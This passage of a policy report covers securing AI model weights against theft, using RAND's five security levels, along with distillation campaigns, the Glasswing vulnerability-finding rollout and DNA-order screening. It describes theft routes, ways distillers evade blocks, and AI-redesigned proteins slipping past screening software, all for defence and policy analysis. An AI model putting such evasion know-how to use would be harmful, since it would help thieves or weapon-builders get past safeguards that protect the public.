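A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, explains that a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the computing power to run the weights and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or switch it off.

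Training methods may stay valuable longer than stolen weights, which go out of date, because methods can improve a rival's next model. They are also harder to guard, since an engineer can remember a method and take it to a new job, while a large model's weights fill terabytes of storage. A later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Thieves can also steal an employee's login or other access and use a model without copying it.

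Many losses begin with people who already have access. A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for training AI. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote jobs at American companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research and policy agenda for the field, cites both cases. Models from Meta and Mistral leaked online in 2023 and 2024 after the companies shared copies with outsiders. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that hacking is one of many ways China acquires American technology, and that it also buys data from commercial vendors.

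A company whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, but it loses the advantage of being the only one with them. The country may lose more, because a foreign intelligence service could use the stolen model to find weaknesses in hospitals' systems and attack before the hospitals fix them, and a foreign army could skip years of research. Most of this harm falls on people outside the company, so the company may reasonably decline to buy a safeguard that is worth its price to society. The national loss is much smaller if a free model is already nearly as good as the stolen one.

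### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access records, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
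| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers of defence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers of defence |

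Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A company has to guard against every route of attack, because excellent software does nothing to stop an engineer who takes a bribe.

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under half an hour. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The model can still serve customers, because its answers are short pieces of text. One megabyte a second is enough for about 2,500 people who each receive 100 tokens a second. But a service with millions of users would need many such machines, and a thief might copy a different part of the model from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and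 cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed proposals, and nobody has shown that they would stop the attackers they are meant for.

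RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Standard products could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state, and a commercial model has to be connected. A company could more easily protect an unreleased model to this level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements.

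### How long it would take, and where companies stand

Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that AI companies could use their own money to reach level 3 in about one year and level 4 in two to three years. They estimated that level 5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies, so companies that started that month would reach it in mid-2031 at the earliest.

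These are expert judgements, and the agenda gives no calculation for them. Its priorities came from interviews and a workshop with 14 participants, but individual specialists wrote the sections from their own knowledge. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments and could profit if those customers adopted the recommendations. The agenda discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

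Companies don't say publicly which level they have reached. In an undated talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on level 4.

Anthropic has published more about its goals than about its present defences. In May 2025 it adopted a standard, close to RAND's level 3, meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy adds protection against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4.

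In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It wants to make a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list by July 2027. Yet it thinks its models could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in fields that include weapons development, as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if its dates are right, models that foreign states would badly want to steal could exist months before the company finishes these improvements, and about four years before anyone reaches level 5.

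### What a government can add

Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit a company's staff, but they can't share classified warnings with people who lack security clearances. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving some employees clearances and the rest unclassified reports on how foreign states operate. The government can also investigate and arrest suspected spies. It also needs information from companies. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal law count the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

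Vetting could reduce the risk from insiders. Ordinary employers check criminal records and past jobs. A government security clearance investigation also covers debts, foreign contacts, drug use and patterns of mental health treatment, and lying on the forms can be a crime. This might reveal that an engineer is vulnerable to blackmail. It would do less to protect against a loyal employee who later becomes disgruntled, so companies would still need to monitor access to their models' weights.

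Government hackers can test a company's defences with methods that private testers don't have. Their agencies would have to reveal some of what they know for the test to be useful, but an agency that uses a secret software flaw for its own spying has a reason not to disclose it. The government also has secure sites that could host frontier AI development. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets but would need more work first.

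The government could help companies pay for security, build secure data centres for several companies to share, or promise to buy from companies that reach a given security level. It could also set the same minimum for every developer, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. A minimum would suit levels 3 and 4, which companies can reach by themselves. Public money is easier to justify for level 5, where the extra protection is expensive and mostly benefits people outside the company.

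Gekker and colleagues also want the United States to decide in advance what penalties, such as sanctions, it would impose on a state that steals or sabotages AI. A rival now has little idea how it would be punished for a theft. The government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but it often can't prove this in public without exposing its sources, so a threat that depends on public proof would be weak.

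Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They address their eight proposals to the president, who can do a good deal without Congress because the executive branch already controls intelligence sharing, clearances and the terms of federal contracts. Congress would generally have to pass legislation to provide large sums of money or impose duties on companies that don't sell to the government. The argument for state involvement is strongest for defending against foreign intelligence services, whose attacks, according to Gekker and colleagues, are more than any single company can handle. It is weaker for ordinary precautions such as tracking copies of the model weights, which a company can afford and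 has its own reasons to take.

### What protection costs

Security slows research. An engineer on an isolated network, for example, can't simply download public software or send a result to a colleague outside. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, partly to measure the lost productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published how much productivity was lost. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which also make it harder for staff to work together.

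Rules on staff could do as much damage. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign. A company that required clearances for work on its best models would lose some of the people who know how to make them better and safer. Gekker and colleagues mention a milder option, in which the government checks staff for particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. That could let foreign staff stay, although they would probably face the closest scrutiny.

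Secrecy also makes outside oversight harder. If only thirty people may work with a model's weights, independent assessors have to compete for those places or study the model through a restricted interface. Developers could provide both security and oversight by building interfaces that allow thorough testing but prevent copying, which is already part of level 3.

A company that relies on the state for its buildings, clearances and warnings will find it harder to refuse the state's other demands. The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 and its Memorandum 11 against suppliers' limits on use give developers good reason to worry that officials would withdraw a clearance in a contract dispute. Written grounds for withdrawal and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Government systems are also not always safer. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations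 that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, competitors can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers the company sells. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models.

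Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this. A billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of the weights in the earlier example, and the server sends them out as part of its normal service to customers. RAND's level 3 limits how many questions one account can ask, but a determined developer can open many accounts.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and switched automatically to another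 route when a developer blocked them. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

At talks in Chengdu in July, before the advisory, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

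The Chinese position is partly right. Distillation is legal, developers in many countries use it, and the American agencies call it legitimate and useful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing. The American complaint about deception is stronger, because the six companies allegedly disguised their requests to get round bans on access from China. American companies face no such ban when they distil a Chinese model whose weights have been published.

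It is less clear how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

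The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and the two American models did not come out until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

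They also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was out by the end of July 2026, when Fable 5 had been on sale for less than five weeks in total, so the data probably shaped only the last stages of training. Public evidence shows that distillation helped Chinese developers, but it doesn't prove that distillation was the main cause of their progress. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the two.

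Distillation can matter for security even if it explains little of the commercial gap. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

The agencies advise developers to watch for signs such as a new account that immediately runs at full capacity, and to share what they find with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. That could work well against a known offender, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

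Chinese developers can also buy what they need openly. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) writes that American firms sell specially built training data to Chinese AI companies, and that the government could stop these sales under existing law. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than one on distillation, because the sellers are in the United States and know who their customers are.

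## Companies as gatekeepers: cyber defence and synthetic DNA

A company that knows its customers, such as a seller of AI training data, can act as a gatekeeper by deciding who gets something that could do serious harm. Governments rely on gatekeepers where companies encounter dangerous customers before the government does. AI developers decide who may use a model that finds software flaws. Private firms also own most American power grids, banks and telephone networks, so they often notice an attack before any government agency does. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order by sending in a genetic sequence, can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus.

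### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. Discovering a vulnerability protects nobody until four more steps have been completed.

| Step | Who does it | How the state can help | How the state can cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with a capable AI model | Get such models to defenders | Withhold the models, or keep flaws secret for its own spying |
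| Validation | Security researchers | Pay reviewers and remove duplicate reports | Collect more reports than its staff can review |
| Disclosure | The finder, who tells the software's maintainers privately | Protect companies that share information from lawsuits | Let that protection expire |
| Patching | A software company or volunteer maintainers | Pay maintainers, and tell them which flaws attackers are likely to use | Add another office for them to consult |
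| Installation | Hospitals, utilities, banks and other users | Give small operators money and technical staff | Send so many alerts that users miss the urgent ones |

By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability publishes it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw.

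AI has made finding software flaws much faster but has done less to speed up confirming and fixing them. Suppose reviewers need three weeks to confirm a flaw in a hospital scanner's software, the manufacturer needs two weeks to write a patch, and the hospital needs eight weeks to test and install it. A model that finds the flaw in an hour instead of a month would not shorten those thirteen weeks. Attackers may need far less time. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of a flaw, appeared an average of seven days before patches.

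The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how both states and users can delay the repair of a software flaw. The NSA had reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March. In May, attackers used the flaw to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. Many of the trusts had not installed the patch.

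### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered no developer's safeguards strong enough for a public release. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Roughly 50 organisations had early access. In May, Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms so that partners could publish their findings, ITPro reported in *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

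Anthropic chose the first partners, but the government soon sought to influence the choice of later ones. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with officials. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed.

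The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it, but it gives little direct help to a rural hospital with unusual equipment.

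The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that choosing early partners jointly under Executive Order 14409, signed on the day of the expansion, could create a tiered system in which some companies get the best models before their competitors. The same problem exists when a developer chooses alone. Amazon and Google, for example, are Glasswing partners and also invest in Anthropic. Officials might have fewer commercial conflicts, but they could favour political allies or neglect foreign hospitals. Publishing the selection criteria would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot.

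Organisations that get access also need help using it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, researcher Jam Kraprayoon points out that hospitals often have tight budgets and small security teams. They need tools that fit their work and have been tested in realistic conditions, and people to install those tools. Kraprayoon's colleague Christopher Covino suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories test such tools with the operators of industrial equipment.

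### What Mythos found

In the first month or so of Glasswing, its partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

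Anthropic separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies build much of the internet on such code, but volunteers often maintain it. By 22 May the results for the most serious flaws were as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated a suspected flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had assessed it | 1,752 |
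| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The model was right that a flaw existed 90.6% of the time, but right about both its existence and its severity only 62.4% of the time. The count of 530 also includes some unchecked reports that maintainers had asked to receive directly. Patches took an average of two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

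The backlog has grown since then. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total a month later at 37,966, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes.

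*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, but the total must be higher, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos. The figure evidently leaves out much of what partners repair in their own products, and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck also has a commercial stake in the question because it sells information about vulnerabilities. But even if the figure is a severe undercount, most of Anthropic's open-source findings would still be unrepaired.

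VulnCheck found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had used two of them. The low number known to have been used could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed the important ones in time.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a volunteer to act. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that sign up, may not relieve the volunteers much, because it leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. This is only one project, but its maintainers had to spend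 time on each report they rejected.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the administration launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the cyber defence agency CISA. It is meant to collect and check reports of flaws found by AI, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary.

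Reports enter through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software there sorts them for analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who may then contact the maintainers.

In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the clearinghouse did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Treasury did not specifically request money for it for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. A central store of unpatched flaws is also a very valuable target for spies and criminals.

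Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse. Private groups had already set up their own, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and Stamos would rebuild the agency, which lost staff and partnerships under President Trump. Moussouris likewise thought the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers that CISA and CERT had built. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA is also missing from the Super Intelligence Force, and that experts expect its absence to make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

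The specialists saw more value in the later steps. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell a software maintainer with fifty vulnerability reports which three to fix first. It can also tell a water company how to protect a machine that nobody can patch. Private clearinghouses have less of this information.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but published no figures. There is still no public evidence that it has made patching faster. The administration could test this by comparing how long similar flaws stay unpatched with and without Gold Eagle's help. Moussouris urged the administration to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the effort had helped.

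Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing what they discover. Experts think Gold Eagle's success will depend on whether they share it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A company that reports a flaw in its own product creates a record that a court could later order it to produce. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators when they share information about cyber threats. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley advises companies to check whether the Act covers what they send to Gold Eagle.

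Those protections expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Repeated short extensions are a poor basis for a programme that relies on companies admitting their weaknesses.

The federal government has the least power over whether patches are installed. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but those orders generally don't bind private companies. A hospital can therefore receive a validated report, a finished patch and an urgent warning, and still not install the patch.

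### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, study diseases and engineer useful microbes. Someone with enough skill could also use it to build a dangerous virus or make a toxin, without stealing a sample from a secure laboratory. Buying the DNA is only one step towards a weapon, but it is a good place to intervene because most buyers depend on a commercial supplier.

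Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence, and usually the protein it would produce, with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a worrying match, an expert decides whether the sequence is dangerous or merely resembles one that is, because many harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones. The supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order, since a vaccine laboratory may need a sequence that the supplier would never send to a private address.

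Companies began screening DNA synthesis orders largely by themselves. Several leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Some suppliers outside it also screen orders, but others do little or no screening.

### What the law requires

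In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework to encourage screening. Scientists with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they followed it. Those suppliers would screen orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities. The framework began with sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and was to cover sequences of 50 or more from October 2026. It also applied to manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

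The purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make compliance verifiable. He also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding. The August deadline passed without a replacement, and federally funded laboratories were still waiting for one at the end of the year. The order aimed at stricter screening than the 2024 framework, but in the short term it left scientists and suppliers unsure which rules to follow.

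The framework didn't require every supplier to screen. A privately funded laboratory could keep buying from any supplier, and a supplier that didn't want federally funded customers could ignore the framework. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would close this gap by having the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers.

Some narrower American laws already bind suppliers by restricting possession of certain dangerous pathogens, including genetic material that could produce some viruses, and by requiring licences for many exports of pathogen genes. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges governments to prevent private work on biological weapons, but it doesn't explicitly require screening of DNA orders.

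Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Separate British security laws require laboratories to notify the authorities if they hold listed pathogens or certain genetic material from them. The European Union also controls exports of such material. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would also place duties on makers of benchtop machines. The proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

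### Testing the screening software with AI-designed proteins

Screening software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, so it may miss a protein that works in the same way but has an unfamiliar sequence. AI tools for protein design can now produce many such sequences. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested how well the software detected them.

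The researchers used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins and parts of viruses. They ran these through four screening programs, which were good at catching the original proteins but much less consistent with the redesigned ones. The programs' developers then worked with the researchers on improvements, after which the software caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to keep working.

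It is hard to tell how much danger the remaining 3% represents. The researchers made none of the proteins and estimated which ones would work from their predicted shapes, so many of the missed designs might be useless. The test also measured the software only under known conditions, and does not measure the risk from a supplier that never runs it.

The researchers handled their discovery much as security researchers handle a software vulnerability. They warned developers, suppliers and officials first, and published after the improved software was available. They placed the most sensitive data with a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking for it. The repair reached many customers quickly because many suppliers use the same few programs, whereas in open-source software thousands of maintainers and users have to act separately.

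Even with better screening software, a supplier usually can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so checking each order separately has limits. In a 2023 exercise that the FBI had approved, researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system that would let suppliers share information about fraudulent or malicious customers. Such a system would need rules on privacy and competition, since customers' orders can reveal valuable research.

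### Who pays, and when a law is necessary

| | Cyber defence | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for protection | Developers, maintainers and the users who install patches | Suppliers, which may pass the cost on to customers |
| Who is liable | American software licences usually exclude most liability for flaws | The United States has no special liability rule for suppliers, so victims would rely largely on ordinary negligence law |
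| What happens if one company opts out | Others can still fix their own systems, but a developer that releases a powerful hacking model helps attackers everywhere | Dangerous customers can go to that supplier |

Screening DNA orders need not be expensive. If software flags 1% of orders and an expert's review of each flagged order costs $100, the reviews add an average of $1 per order. But almost all the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA, so suppliers, like AI developers, have commercial reasons to do too little.

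A single supplier that doesn't screen can also undo most of the protection. Imagine ten suppliers of equal size, nine of which catch 97% of dangerous orders while the tenth doesn't screen. A malicious buyer who chooses a supplier at random will fail about 87% of the time, but one who looks for the tenth will succeed every time. Voluntary screening therefore works poorly against buyers who shop around, as the people most worth stopping probably will.

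This is a strong case for legally requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders, with the government placing occasional test orders to check that screening works. The main drawback would be delays to legitimate research, which the law could limit by letting established laboratories register in advance. A national law would not cover foreign suppliers, so governments would also need similar rules abroad or checks on imports.

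Reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle is different, because a company that doesn't take part withholds only its own reports. Compulsory reporting could also overwhelm a centre that already has too few analysts, and the government can't sensibly fine volunteers for being slow to fix bugs. For now it would gain more by paying reviewers, supporting volunteer maintainers and making the legal protections permanent.

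It makes more sense to impose legal duties on commercial software companies, since they sell the product and can pay staff to maintain it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 it will also require them to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates during a product's support period. American buyers have to negotiate such commitments in their contracts, which is easier for a large bank than for a small hospital.

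The limited release of Mythos depended on one company's restraint, and Anthropic expected it to work only briefly. In June it predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without adequate safeguards. If one does, every organisation that hasn't installed its patches will be exposed, however careful Anthropic has been. A law could require safeguards from all developers within a country's reach, but not from a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The time before comparable models arrive is therefore most useful if governments use it to get patches installed.

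## Ownership, investment and joint projects

Every measure described so far leaves AI companies in private hands. A government can also enter the industry by building its own models, buying shares in a developer, ordering one to work for it, or taking one over. By 2026, such ideas had moved from policy papers into White House discussions and a Senate bill. The table lists the main options, starting with the least state control.

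| Option | Who owns the weights | Who directs research | Who pays | US legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models beside private ones | The state owns its models, and companies own theirs | Agencies and companies, separately | Taxpayers, for the public models | Existing agency powers, with money from Congress |
| Public-utility regulation | Companies | Companies, within rules on whom they serve and what else they own | Customers and investors | Needs a new statute |
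| Minority shareholding | The company | Its managers, unless the shares carry votes or a veto | Taxpayers, unless the company donates the shares | Clear for a few agencies, disputed for others |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | The company | The company, with the government setting some priorities | The government pays for what it orders | The Act, most of which expires on 11 December 2026 |
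| Joint public–private project | Whoever the agreement names | A joint leadership | Governments and companies | Contracts, though large sums need Congress |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | Taxpayers, including compensation for the owners | Needs a new statute |

### Public models and public-utility rules

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the United States to combine public models with public-utility rules. The government would build its own data centres, train models for defence and public services, and hire the engineers to do this work. Private developers would continue to build their own models.

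The main security argument for government-owned AI models is that they would make states less dependent on private suppliers. Musk's control of Starlink, for example, gave one supplier influence over a war. A government with its own models would have an alternative. It could also bargain harder, because suppliers would know that it could do the work itself, and its engineers could judge whether a private product was worth the price.

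Existing public programmes are small and rely heavily on private companies. The NAIRR pilot programme depends on companies to contribute much of the computing power it gives researchers. The president's 2025 budget requested $455 million for the Energy Department's FASST initiative, which was to use government supercomputers and data. Five technology companies planned to spend up to 1,800 times that amount on infrastructure in 2026.

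A public laboratory on that budget couldn't keep up with the frontier, but not every use requires a frontier model. If a supplier withdrew, an intelligence agency could keep working with a model a year behind the best. Such a model would be much less useful for finding software flaws before attackers do, because the attackers might have a better one.

Public-utility rules would let companies keep their model weights but limit their market power. One such rule, structural separation, stops the owner of essential infrastructure from also selling products that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway that sold coal could overcharge rival mines or refuse to serve them. In AI, the same rule would separate chipmaking, cloud computing and model development, all of which Google does. Sitaraman and Pascal would also restrict foreign ownership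 and require companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

Requiring AI companies to serve all customers equally could conflict with security. A strict rule would have forbidden Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, so Congress would have to write an exception for dangerous abilities. The rule might also affect military contracts, because it could allow a usage policy that applied equally to every customer but might forbid one written specially for the Pentagon.

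### Shares in technology companies

The US government has traditionally supported industry with grants, loans and tax breaks, and it seldom bought shares before 2025. By July 2026, the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 equity or similar deals, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). Some deals include warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price.

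| Company | What the government received | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (computer chips) | 9.9% of the shares | No voting or governance rights, but warrants for up to 5% more if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | $400 million of preferred stock | Put the Pentagon in line to become the largest shareholder |
| Vulcan Elements (magnets) | $50 million of shares, and warrants | Part of a package with a $620 million Pentagon loan |
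| ReElement Technologies (rare-earth processing) | Warrants | Part of the same package |

The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out. Roytburg put their value at $42 billion in July 2026, but the shares give Washington little say over what Intel does. WBHM's *The U.S. government is taking a stake in Intel. It's rare* reports that the deal came without voting or governance rights. Only the warrants bear directly on security, because they discourage Intel from selling its factories.

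A state can also gain some control over a company without taking a share of its profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar veto over the transfer of an AI company's model weights would improve national security more than a tenth of the company's profits would.

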